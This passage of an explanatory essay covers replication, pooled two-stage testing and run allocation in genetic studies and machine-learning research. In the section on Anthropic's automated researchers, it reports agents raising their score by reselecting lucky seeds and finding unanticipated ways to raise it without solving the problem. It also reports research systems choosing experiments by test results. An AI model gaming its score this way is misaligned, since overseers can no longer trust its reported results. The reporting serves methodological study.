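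Winsvold and colleagues then combined the two cohorts, and two other variants passed the threshold, with P-values of 4.5×10⁻⁸ and 4.8×10⁻⁸. In the Norwegian data alone, those two had P-values of about 1.5×10⁻⁴ and 2×10⁻⁵, so the strict gate would not have promoted them. The researchers had expected this kind of loss, estimating that the Norwegian data had a 48% chance of detecting a common variant that raises the risk by 30%, compared with 97% for the combined data.

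But pooling used both cohorts, so no independent data remained to test the two new variants on. Both only just passed, and their effects are probably overstated. Winsvold and colleagues say the variants still need replication. Geneticists may have to wait years for another cohort of patients, whereas a machine-learning group can produce fresh runs whenever it has the compute.

### Fresh runs in AI research

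The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT model in as few steps as possible, already uses a form of replication. Each record must reach a fixed validation loss, averaged over eight seeds. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that took part in the contest using Prime Intellect's software. In an 85.5-hour run, an agent based on the model Kimi K3 ran roughly ninety screening experiments and produced 19 validated records.

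Averaging over eight seeds cuts the noise to 35% of a single run's, but an agent can still choose the luckiest average. If an agent tested ten equally good recipes with eight seeds each and submitted the best, the result would overstate the recipe's performance by about 0.54 standard deviations of single-run noise, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten single runs. To remove the bias completely, the agent would have to choose the recipe first and then run eight new seeds once.

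Some automated systems instead select on the final test. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project from start to finish and write the paper. They invented a classification puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the underlying language models could not have seen the answers in training.

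Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal scoring step that had access to test results, although neither trained its models on the test data. It favoured experiments with strong test scores even when their training or validation results were weak. Zhang and Zhao's AutoML system had made the same mistake, and fresh test data would expose it in each case.

A reader of the finished paper is unlikely to notice this flaw. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect it and other flaws in the systems' work. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require logs and code. The model still got about a quarter of the cases wrong with this extra material, so logs are a useful addition to replication but a poor substitute for it.

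### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The researchers tested the agents' ideas first on the data used in the search, then on new datasets, and finally at production scale.

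The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{strong model's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}.$$

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so a training run took less than two hours. The agents had separate workspaces but shared findings and code, and they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked.

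Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about \$18,000 in compute and model use.

When the agents chose their own topics, they soon clustered on a few directions, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues prevented this by giving each agent a different starting direction, which also helped the agents progress faster and reach a higher final score.

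The 0.97 is a screening result, even though it comes from test data that the models had not trained on. Wen and colleagues say the test set was in effect a validation set because the agents could submit without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also found other ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. A cap on submissions helped only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

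The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding datasets that the search had not used. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. The best idea worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, probably because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there. These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because a lucky seed on the chat data would not have helped on mathematics or coding.

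These tests also show why the fresh data should come from a different source. Each dataset already had a second test set of different or harder questions, but in mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also did well on it. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

The last test was at production scale. The team tried one of the top ideas, which had scored 0.78 in the search, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the model's preferences poorly, because they tried only one simple way of asking. The idea may still work at that scale, but a group relying on the search score would have expected a large gain.

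### Replicating the code or the idea

To move that idea to production, the team had to reimplement it in a different system, and a new implementation can perform differently from the original. A group that wants to confirm a win therefore has to decide whether to rerun the winning program or have someone write a new one from a description of the idea.

In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wrote short specifications of ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as a rule for stopping training early, and left the coding details open. Language models then turned each specification into many independent programs. The audit covered 3,048 attempts on 31 tabular-data tasks.

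The main comparison used 18 of the tasks. For each of four ideas, five programs entered a selection round, and twelve fresh programs implementing the same idea served as a reference. Ning and colleagues chose the idea whose five programs had the best average and kept the best of the five. They then compared that program with the idea's twelve fresh programs on data not used for selection. They did this once with models limited to a few calls and once with agents that could work more freely.

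| Gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Limited calls | Free agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh implementations of the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The 95% intervals for the differences run from 0.08 to 0.82 and from 0.05 to 1.12. The choice of program mattered a great deal on a few tasks, which account for most of the gap. For the median task, the gap was only 0.03 points with limited calls and 0.02 with free agents. The averages also include penalties for programs that crashed or did not follow the specification. Among programs that a language model judged faithful to the specification, the gap for free agents was 0.33 points, and leaving out a single task reduced it to 0.01.

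The selected program's advantage was at least partly real, because it appeared again on new data. A group that plans to use the program unchanged should therefore rerun it. If the group instead plans to build the idea into another system, it should test fresh implementations, because one selected program's gain is weaker evidence of what the next version will achieve. In genetics, the working group likewise advised testing a similar population first and expected tests in other populations to follow.

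Repeating an idea properly means paying for both new programs and new seeds. Suppose a group writes $J$ programs and runs each with $K$ seeds. If $\sigma_M$ is the spread between programs and $\sigma_R$ the spread between seeds, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JK}.$$

With a cost of $c_M$ to write a program and $c_R$ to run one seed, the total cost is $J(c_M + K c_R)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when the number of seeds per program is

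$$K^* = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_M}\sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_R}}.$$

Running more seeds per program is worthwhile when scores vary widely between seeds or when a program takes much longer to write than a seed takes to run. In the audit, writing and checking a program took 2.6 times as long as running one seed with limited calls, and 3.7 times as long with free agents. A second seed would have been worthwhile only if those ratios had exceeded about 13 and 9.5, respectively, so the best plan was one seed per program. However, scores in this audit varied unusually little between seeds, and most programs scored exactly the same on all three.

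Neural networks often vary more between seeds. If seeds cause twice as much spread as programs, and writing a program takes the same resources as one run, the formula gives two seeds per program. If a run takes four times the resources of writing a program, the best number falls back to one. Each new program also comes with a new seed, so when writing a program takes few resources compared with running it, writing another one averages out both kinds of variation.

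In their main tests, Ning and colleagues found no reliable difference between choosing ideas by the result of one program and choosing them by the average of five. Fresh implementations may therefore be more useful for estimating how well a chosen idea will work than for choosing it.

### What a strict gate loses

The main drawback of a strict gate is that it rejects real but small effects. Chen and colleagues measured this by checking an earlier study of the genetics of height, with about 134,000 people, against a later study of about 694,000, which they treated as the truth. At the usual threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, the earlier study found 157 of the later study's roughly 1,100 regions of the genome, and no false ones. A threshold ten times looser would have added 61 regions, of which 60 were real. Loosening it tenfold again would have added another 96, of which 95 were real.

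These figures look somewhat better than they should, because the later study included the people from the earlier one and could repeat some of its errors. In simulations where the truth was known, 93% of the regions added by the first step were real. The result also depends on study size. In a study of blood fats with about 20,000 people, the first step added 10 regions across three traits, and only 6 were real.

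Chen and colleagues recommend the strict threshold when each follow-up is expensive, as with building an animal model, and a looser one when a few false positives do little harm. For a training recipe, this supports applying the strict threshold before a large training run, but not before every small edit.

Supporters of pooling also object that a strict gate wastes the screening data, because combining both stages usually gives more power than using the second stage alone. In one common situation, reusing the old data can be as safe as collecting new data. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a team that picks the best of several models on a set of questions, trains an update of the winner, and wants to know whether the update is better than its parent.

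The usual practice is to discard the old answers and test both models on new questions. But the winner's inflated score is now the score to beat. In the estimated gain,

$$\text{update's score} - \text{winner's score},$$

the winner's luck counts against the update, so reuse tends to prevent false upgrades. It is also cheaper, because the team already has the winner's answers. With 256 new evaluations, it can compare the models on 256 old questions but only 128 new ones.

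Chen and Li proved that a test based on how many answers an update corrects and how many it spoils keeps the rate of false upgrades at or below 5%, even if the candidate models tend to fail on the same questions. However, the winner's luck also hides real gains. In experiments with two open language models, reusing data was more accurate than a fresh test of the same cost when updates brought small improvements that the fresh test often missed. In two other experiments that mixed good and harmful updates, reuse showed no clear advantage.

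The same thing happens to an autoresearch agent that compares each new edit with its lowest recorded loss. At the noise floor Zanolini and Le measured, the best of 16 useless edits looks about 0.029 bits per byte better than it is. If the agent keeps that edit, a later real improvement of 0.016 will look 0.013 worse than the record on average. The agent is then less likely to accept another false win, but it will reject most real improvements until it reruns the baseline.

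Chen and Li's guarantee applies only if the team fixes its update method before seeing the scores on the old questions. Chen and Li give an example in which using those scores to choose the update breaks the guarantee. Anthropic's agents could read each score before deciding what to try next, so the guarantee would not cover them, and they would still need fresh data to confirm a win.

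## The case for pooling the evidence and allocating runs step by step

A group that judges its winners only on fresh runs ignores the screening results it already has. Those results are biased upwards, but they are still informative, because a candidate that passed the screen easily is more likely to be real than one that barely passed. The group can instead count the screening runs as evidence and raise the threshold to allow for the selection. It can go further and drop the fixed division into screening and confirmation, using each result to decide what to run next.

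### Testing both stages together

Two-stage genetic studies test all the markers on part of the sample, then only the promising ones on the rest. Researchers usually treated the second stage as a replication and analysed it alone. Skol, Scott and colleagues (2006) showed in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* that combining the data from both stages finds more real associations at the same false-positive rate.

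Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be a marker's results in the two stages, each measured in standard errors, and let $\pi$ be the share of the sample in stage one (in earlier formulas $\pi$ was the base rate). The combined statistic is

$$z_J = \sqrt{\pi}\,z_1 + \sqrt{1-\pi}\,z_2.$$

The square roots weight each stage by its amount of data and keep the standard deviation of $z_J$ at 1. The resulting $z_J$ is roughly what the researchers would have got by analysing the whole sample at once.

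Every promoted marker did well in stage one, partly by luck, and that luck is now part of $z_J$. The threshold therefore has to allow for all the markers in the screen and not just the promoted ones. Pan, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies*, give the equation for it. With $M$ markers and a promotion cutoff $C_1$, the final cutoff $C_J$ is the value for which a marker with no effect satisfies

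$$\Pr\left(|z_1|>C_1 \text{ and } |z_J|>C_J\right) = \frac{0.05}{M}.$$

Suppose a study screens 500,000 markers on half of its sample and promotes 1% of the useless ones, about 5,000, to stage two. A test that uses only the stage-two data must correct for 5,000 tests, so its cutoff is 4.42. For the combined statistic, the equation gives a cutoff of 5.32. Using 4.42 for the combined statistic as well would produce about four false findings per study, when the aim is one in every twenty studies.

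The combined test is stricter, but a real marker also scores higher on it. The table shows the chance of detecting a marker whose result would average 6 in the whole sample, and so 4.24 in each half.

| Useless markers promoted | Stage two alone | Both stages combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (5,000 markers) | 41% | 74% |
| 0.01% (50 markers) | 53% | 59% |

Testing every marker on the whole sample would detect a marker with the assumed effect 75% of the time, and the combined test with the looser screen detects it almost as often. With the stricter screen, combining the stages gains little, because the screen discards 36% of such markers before stage two and later analysis can't recover them.

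Simulations consistently show that pooling the evidence increases power, but the size of the gain varies. *Robust Association Tests for the Replication of Genome-Wide Association Studies* found an increase of up to about 16 percentage points, less than Skol and colleagues found. Barrett and Nsengimana (2011), in *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits*, repeatedly split data on 697 people in half and simulated traits for them. For one gene that affected a trait, the second half alone gave a significant result in 75 of 200 data sets, compared with 146 for the combined analysis.

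Pooling can also change the findings of a finished study. Pan and colleagues reanalysed two markers from a diabetes study that had screened 392,935 markers and followed up 57. One of the two, which the original study had not reported, passed the corrected threshold of about 1.3×10⁻⁷ in three of the four versions of the combined test they tried. Researchers who pool should therefore choose the version before they see the results.

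For a machine-learning group, the benefit depends on how much of the evidence comes from the screen. In the 10,000-run example, the screen supplies only one of a promoted candidate's 17 runs. Counting it raises the power of the final test by less than one percentage point, so ignoring it costs next to nothing. If a group instead gives each candidate eight screening runs and each promoted candidate eight more, pooling raises the overall chance of finding a real improvement from 35 to 54%, with the same number of false wins. (Here the screen passes 5% of useless candidates, and the true gain again equals the noise floor.)

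Firms that test several versions of a web page at once face the same choice. In *Statistical inference in two-stage online controlled experiments with treatment selection and validation*, Deng, Li and Guo (2014) consider an experiment that first compares several new versions with the current one, then tests the best of them against the current version again. They use the data from both stages and correct for having selected the best version.

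Suppose there are four new versions and the two parts are the same size. If the firm pools the data and applies the one-sided 5% cutoff of 1.64, it will declare a false win 14% of the time when none of the versions helps. Raising the cutoff to 2.16 lowers this to 5%. With the higher cutoff, if one version is truly better by two standard errors in each part, the firm picks it and declares a win about 67% of the time, compared with 53% if it bases the test on the second part alone.

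### When a single stage does better

Two stages only make sense if the first one saves money. Rohlfs, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *One-stage design is empirically more powerful than two-stage design*, studied a case where it saved nothing. Genetic data on families provide two independent tests of each marker. One compares families with each other, and the other checks which variants parents passed on to their children. A popular two-stage method used the comparison between families to pick ten markers out of 9,187, then judged those ten by the other test alone. The one-stage method added the two test statistics for every marker and corrected for testing all 9,187.

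In simulated data, the one-stage method detected the easiest relevant marker 85% of the time, and the two-stage method 66%. In one data set that Rohlfs and colleagues examined closely, another relevant marker ranked second on the transmission test but 457th on the screen, so the two-stage method excluded it. The researchers already had all the genotypes, and the smaller correction for multiple tests didn't make up for ignoring most of them.

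Two-stage designs saved money in population genetic studies, but only for a time. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) describes an optimal design that put 30% of the sample in stage one and carried about 1,850 of 500,000 markers into stage two. It cost 40% as much as an equally powerful one-stage study. Stage two took only 13% of the money, even though each genotype cost about 17.5 times as much as in stage one. But the price of testing a person on all the markers was falling fast, and many investigators were already abandoning the two-stage design and testing every participant on the full set.

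Large biobanks then made single-stage studies common. *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication* (Huffman, 2018) compares two studies of how heart rate responds to exercise, both based on UK Biobank. One used all 58,818 people for discovery and had no replication. The other split its sample into about 40,000 people for discovery and 27,000 for replication, and also analysed everyone together. Only half of the regions that were significant in the second study's full sample were significant in its discovery sample, and many missed even the looser threshold for advancing to replication. Some of the regions that missed it were probably real, since the first study also found them and earlier work on separate data had linked them to resting heart rate.

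Huffman concludes that journals may no longer need to require statistical replication for every finding about common variants, and could accept biological evidence until suitable cohorts exist. Huffman recommends more caution for rare variants, to avoid repeating the false positives of the candidate-gene era.

A biobank tests all the markers on a person at once, but a machine-learning training run usually tests one candidate, so fully testing every candidate still takes a lot of compute. In the 10,000-run example, dropping the screen halves the yield.

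### Halving the field after each round

A two-stage plan gives every promoted candidate the same number of runs, even those that do badly in the first few. Successive halving, a method developed in the 2010s for choosing model settings, uses more stages. It uses the same amount of compute in each stage and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one.

With 64 candidates, the 384 runs are split into six rounds of 64. The last column shows the probability that a real improvement survives each round, assuming it is the only one among the 64, its true gain equals the noise floor, and the group judges each round on new runs only.

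| Round | Candidates | Runs for each | Chance that the real improvement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 97% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 99% |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | over 99% |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | over 99% |

The real improvement ranks first about 74% of the time. If the group instead gave all 64 candidates six runs each, using the same total compute, the real improvement would rank first 54% of the time. Ranking candidates on all their runs so far should do slightly better than 74%. Only the first 64 runs test a candidate for the first time, so by this count 83% of the compute goes to retesting.

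Most of the losses happen in the first two rounds, when a candidate has had only one or two runs. Starting with fewer candidates and more runs for each would reduce those losses, but the group would test fewer ideas, and it usually doesn't know in advance which choice is better. Hyperband, which followed in 2016, runs several tournaments with different starting points, for example one with 64 candidates at one run each and one with 16 candidates at four runs each. ASHA (2018) adapts successive halving to many machines working in parallel. It promotes a candidate as soon as its result is among the best so far at its level. This keeps machines from sitting idle until the slowest run in a round finishes, but some early promotions turn out to be mistakes.

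In all three methods, an extra unit of compute usually goes to training the same model for longer rather than training it again with another seed. Results from the early rounds are therefore only proxies for the result of the full training run. A candidate with an unlucky seed also keeps that seed in later rounds, so extra units do not average out seed noise as assumed in the table.

### Allocation rules in research agents

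Most recent research agents don't follow a fixed halving schedule. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that grow a tree of ideas, where each promising idea leads to variations on it. These systems use a search rule or a language model's judgement to decide which branch to extend. A few also take account of the remaining budget. In AlphaLab, a language model shifts from exploring to refining as the number of remaining experiments falls. AdaptiveSearch refines one line of work until progress stalls, then opens several branches.

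PrimeScientist, the system that Yu and colleagues built, chooses between branches at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores and on the remaining budget. If $Q$ is the average score of a branch and $r$ is the fraction of the budget left, the chance of choosing the branch is proportional to

$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right).$$

If two branches score 0.6 and 0.5, the better one gets 55% of the choices at the start, when $\alpha$ is 1. Its share rises to 59% with half the budget left and 86% with a tenth left. Effort is spread more evenly early on because the agent still has the resources to follow up a surprising result.

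On 12 tasks in which agents try to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.702 for a loop like autoresearch. Both had the same token limit, and PrimeScientist made about half as many attempts. But each system searched only once per task, and one task accounts for about two thirds of the difference.

Yu and colleagues also tested the rule itself by replacing $\alpha$ with a constant. Across six tasks, the changing exponent averaged 0.537, compared with 0.507 for a constant 10, 0.502 for a constant 0 (choosing at random), and 0.452 for a constant 3. One would expect 3 to score between the other two constants, so its last place suggests that noise is about as large as the differences. They ran only two searches per task for each constant.

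PrimeScientist's rule is for choosing which idea to develop. Once a plan has a score, choosing it again produces new variations of it rather than repeat runs. On the 12 rediscovery tasks, the system runs each plan twice but records the higher of the two scores. With normally distributed noise, this overstates a plan's value by about 0.56 standard deviations of one run. Averaging the two scores would remove this bias and use the same compute.

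*ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) directly compares ways of dividing repeat runs. The goal is to find the diagnostic experiment that best distinguishes between several possible faults in a training pipeline, when each experiment's usefulness must be estimated from noisy runs. A uniform policy gives every experiment the same number of runs. A focused policy finds the experiment that currently looks most useful and its strongest rival, adds runs to whichever of the two has fewer, and repeats.

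Guo replayed both policies on 167,328 stored training runs. With the same number of runs, the focused policy certified 48.1% of its choices as within 10% of the best possible score, and the uniform policy certified 38.1%. None of the certificates was wrong when Guo checked them against runs that the policies had not used. Accepting choices within 10% of the best, instead of only the exact best, helped much more on some data sets than on others. This change raised the number of certified choices from 50 to 159 out of 240 on one data set, but the number stayed at 1 on a noisier version of the same data.

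The choices improved less than the certificates. On average, the focused policy's choice fell 0.9% short of the best score, and the uniform policy's fell 1.3% short. Focusing is therefore more useful to a group that needs to know its choice is right than to one that only needs a good choice.

### How language models divide a budget

PrimeScientist and ProbeAudit both use allocation rules that people wrote. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested how language models allocate runs on their own. Their environment, Wellocate, simulates a laboratory searching for a good protein variant. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a four-letter string with a hidden true value of at most 8.76. Only the top 7% work, and the environment rejects orders for the rest.

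The model has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and can use each one to test a new candidate or remeasure an old one. A reading is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value, and about 15% of measurements fail and return nothing. At the end the model picks one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

Karim and Keon split the shortfall from the best possible score into two parts:

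$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{pick}} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{found}})}_{\text{exploration loss}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{found}} - V_{\text{pick}})}_{\text{selection loss}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{found}}$ is the true value of the best candidate that the model measured. Exploration loss is high when the search never reached the good candidates. Selection loss is high when the model measured a good candidate but picked a worse one because the worse one scored higher by chance.

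The table gives the results on a computer-generated landscape, which is a fixed set of true values. The guessing rule is a simple script that re-tests its best candidate once a round and otherwise tries small changes to it.

| | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
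| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Every language model did worse than the guessing rule. A second script, which chooses what to try next by fitting a simple model to its readings, spent 38% on re-tests and scored 7.93. Three of the language models re-tested far more than either script. They picked almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but they had measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule, but in 78% of its campaigns it picked a candidate it had measured only once.

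The models that re-tested heavily seem to have done so because they ran out of ideas, rather than out of caution about noise. Even when Karim and Keon removed the noise, these models used half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests. Giving them either a tidy summary of past readings or a description of the landscape changed re-testing by less than five percentage points, while a list of ten untried candidates cut it by 18 to 31 points.

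On two landscapes from real protein data, the best script used at most 1% of its measurements for re-tests. The good candidates there are much further apart, so one measurement is usually enough to rank them correctly. The ten best lie within 2.95 and 6.80 noise standard deviations of the top on the two proteins, compared with 0.32 on the generated landscape. Re-testing became worthwhile only when Karim and Keon raised the noise to about four times its real level for one protein and eight times for the other. Over-confirmation was also much more harmful on one of the proteins. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried about four and two different candidates per campaign there and scored 1.12 and 0.84, while the guessing rule scored 6.09.

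Karim and Keon then checked whether re-testing candidates at the end would have recovered Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection loss. They replayed its campaigns on the generated landscape and replaced the last four measurements with re-tests of its top three candidates. This recovered only 23% of the loss, and replacing the last two rounds recovered 27%. By then the model had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, and the re-tests could cover only a few of them.

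They take this as a sign that confirmation has to run through the whole campaign. The replay shows that a short final round is too little, but it doesn't test steady confirmation directly, and another of their results suggests otherwise. A small policy that they trained by trial and error on generated landscapes almost never re-tested its best candidates, yet it still picked better than all five language models. On this task, finding good new candidates may matter more than checking old ones.

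The models were also restricted to no tools and to either no reasoning or the lowest reasoning setting. When Karim and Keon switched reasoning on for two of the models that had re-tested heavily, those models still spent 69% and 82% of their measurements on re-tests.

### Bias from choosing along the way

Pooling biases the estimated size of a gain upward. If a useless candidate passes a 5% screen on one run and then gets 16 fresh ones, the average of all 17 runs will typically overstate its gain by 0.12 noise standard deviations. With eight runs in each stage, the overstatement is 0.36. A group can reduce the bias by using all the runs to decide whether a gain is real and only the fresh ones to estimate its size. That estimate will still be a little too high for candidates that barely pass the final test, because their fresh runs were probably lucky too.

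Successive halving keeps this bias small if the group reports only the last round. If all 64 candidates are useless, the one with the best six-run average will look about 0.96 noise standard deviations better than it is. In the last round, the better of two candidates, each averaged over 32 fresh runs, will look only 0.10 better.

Another remedy is to shrink the estimates. Deng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests*, warn against taking significant results at face value and propose corrections, one of them based on a method called empirical Bayes. In its simplest form, a group uses its past experiments to estimate how widely true gains vary. If they centre on zero with standard deviation $s$, and a new estimate has standard error $\tau$, the corrected gain is

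$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\times\text{measured gain}.$$

With $s = 0.008$ bits per byte and a noise floor of 0.016, a gain of 0.030 from a single run shrinks to 0.006, while the same gain averaged over 16 runs shrinks only to 0.024. If the assumed spread of true gains is right, the corrected figures are accurate on average, even for winners. If the group has run few experiments, or its new ideas differ from its old ones, the assumed spread may be wrong, which would make the correction wrong too.

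A group can also plan its runs with the final estimate in mind. *MUSE* (2025) describes a two-stage method that balances picking the best of several treatments against measuring its effect precisely. With enough data, the estimate is as precise as if the researchers had known the best treatment from the start and used Neyman allocation, which gives each side of the comparison runs in proportion to its standard deviation. This would help with the unstable configuration that Zanolini and Le found, whose standard deviation was 0.112 against the baseline's 0.011. With 22 runs in total, an equal split estimates the difference with a standard error of 0.034. Giving 20 runs to the unstable configuration and two to the baseline reduces it to 0.026.

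Deciding after each result whether to continue can increase the rate of false wins. A group that checks an ordinary 5% test at five points during an experiment, and stops at the first significant result, will declare a false win about 14% of the time. Guo's method avoids this by dividing the permitted error among the checks. The first check gets half of it, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, and these fractions never add up to more than one, however long the experiment lasts. In exchange for being able to stop at any time, the group must make each check stricter than a single test would be.

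### Errors that both stages share

More data of the same kind, pooled or not, cannot correct an error that affects all the data. In Barrett and Nsengimana's simulations, ten of the twelve genes that most often passed the first stage for one trait had no effect on it, but most of those ten happened to be correlated with the variants that did. The same correlations were present in both halves of the data, so the second stage alone often confirmed these genes, and the combined test confirmed them more often. One gene with no effect passed in 79 of 200 data sets with the second stage alone and in 140 with the combined test. For a trait with no genetic causes, both methods gave a false finding in 9 of the 200 data sets, close to the intended 5%.

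Pooling is worse than a strict gate when only the screen is flawed. Sha, Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Joint Analysis for Genome-Wide Association Studies in Family-Based Designs*, simulated a population of two ancestral groups whose trait values differed for reasons unrelated to the markers. The screening test, which compares families, flagged 70 to 86% of the markers that had no effect, when it should have flagged 5%. This does limited harm in the ordinary two-stage method, because the final test compares children with their own parents and so is not affected by ancestry. A combined test would have carried the error into the final result. Sha and colleagues had to correct the screening test for ancestry before they could pool safely. The combined test then found more real effects than the two-stage method.

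A research group faces the same risk if it screens changes on a proxy, such as small models, and confirms them in the real setting. A change that helps only small models will do well in the screen, and pooling the results treats that success as evidence about large models. A group should therefore pool only runs that measure the same thing.

Measurements can also drift during a long project, for instance after a change in hardware or software. In one of Guo's simulations, the runs used to rank experiments no longer matched current conditions. At the largest shift, the method's error bounds held in only 7.5% of cases, but it issued certificates in 170 of 200, five of them wrong. Most choices were still correct, but the certificates did not indicate that their guarantee no longer held.

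Splitting one data set into two halves is only a partial defence. Huffman points out that the halves of a biobank are not truly independent, because they went through the same collection, processing and quality checks. Thomas and colleagues regard the two-stage design as an efficient way to make discoveries rather than a form of replication. They recommend pooling the stages to find associations, then testing the few strongest in a separate study of a similar population with similar methods. A machine-learning group could likewise pool its runs during the search and reserve one set of test data solely for the few candidates it intends to build on.

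## The case for spending little on confirmation

Strict replication and pooling both help a group find out which of its apparent improvements are real, but a group that only wants better models may not need to know. If it keeps ten changes and four of them do nothing, the other six still improve the model, and the group can use the runs it saved on confirmation to test more ideas. The fullest versions of this argument come from research on online experiments, where a firm profits from the total effect of its changes whether or not it knows which ones worked.

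### When to adopt a change that looks better

In an A/B test, a firm shows a changed website to some users and the current one to others. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, model the firm as gaining the change's true effect, which may be negative, if it adopts the change, and nothing if it doesn't. The firm should therefore adopt a change whenever the expected effect, given the test result, is above zero.

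Suppose the true effects of proposals follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and a test measures each effect with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $e$. After a measured gain $x$, the expected true effect is

$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(x-\mu).$$

This is the empirical Bayes correction for winners again, except that it shrinks the result towards the average proposal and not towards zero. The expected effect is positive when

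$$x > -\frac{\mu e^2}{s^2}.$$

The threshold for accepting a proposal is high when the average proposal does harm, when the test is noisy, or when proposals differ little from each other. If the average proposal has no effect, the threshold is zero, and the group should accept anything that looks better, however noisy the test is.

The table applies the rule to five-minute training runs, with a noise floor of 0.016 bits per byte and a spread of 0.008 in the true effects of edits. It compares two ways to use 160 runs, assuming that the baseline's value is known and that gains from different edits add up.

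| Average effect of an edit | Measured gain needed after 1 run | Measured gain needed after 16 runs | Total gain from 160 edits, 1 run each | Total gain from 10 edits, 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.029 |
| 0.002 worse | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.103 | 0.020 |
| 0.010 worse | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.0026 |

When the average edit is neutral, testing 160 edits once each gains eight times as much as testing ten edits sixteen times each. Sixteen runs improve the decision about each edit, but they only double the expected gain from it. When the average edit makes the model worse by more than the typical spread between edits, testing the ten edits sixteen times gains more, because one run can't identify the rare good edit reliably enough. About six runs per edit would be best in that case.

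Goldberg and Johndrow fitted a similar model, with a heavier-tailed distribution of effects, to the tests that eBay ran in 2016. The average change lowered revenue by about 0.02%, which is very little compared with how much the effects varied from change to change. For a test of typical precision, the best cutoff was a one-sided P-value of 0.45, which is close to accepting every change that looks like an improvement.

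By this standard, the group in the 10,000-run example should adopt every candidate without testing any, because some candidates are good, the rest are useless, and none are harmful. This is an odd result, and it means the argument for light testing depends on how much damage the bad proposals do, which can't be inferred from the base rate alone.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

The table assumes normally distributed effects, so very large gains almost never occur. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) found that if a few ideas have very large effects, a firm should test more ideas with fewer users each.

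In their model, a firm divides a fixed number of users among tests of its ideas. The model assumes that gains add up, ideas are independent, measurement errors are normally distributed, and tests use no resource other than users. The firm runs all the tests at once, so it can't use early results to decide what to test next.

The answer depends on a tail coefficient, $\alpha$. For large effects, the chance that an idea's effect exceeds $\delta$ falls roughly as $\delta^{-\alpha}$, so a small $\alpha$ means that huge effects are relatively common. The working version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a short argument for where the dividing line falls. Suppose the firm adopts only ideas that score several standard errors above zero. A test on $n$ users has a standard error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it finds the ideas whose effects exceed some $c/\sqrt{n}$.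 The expected gain from one test is then proportional to

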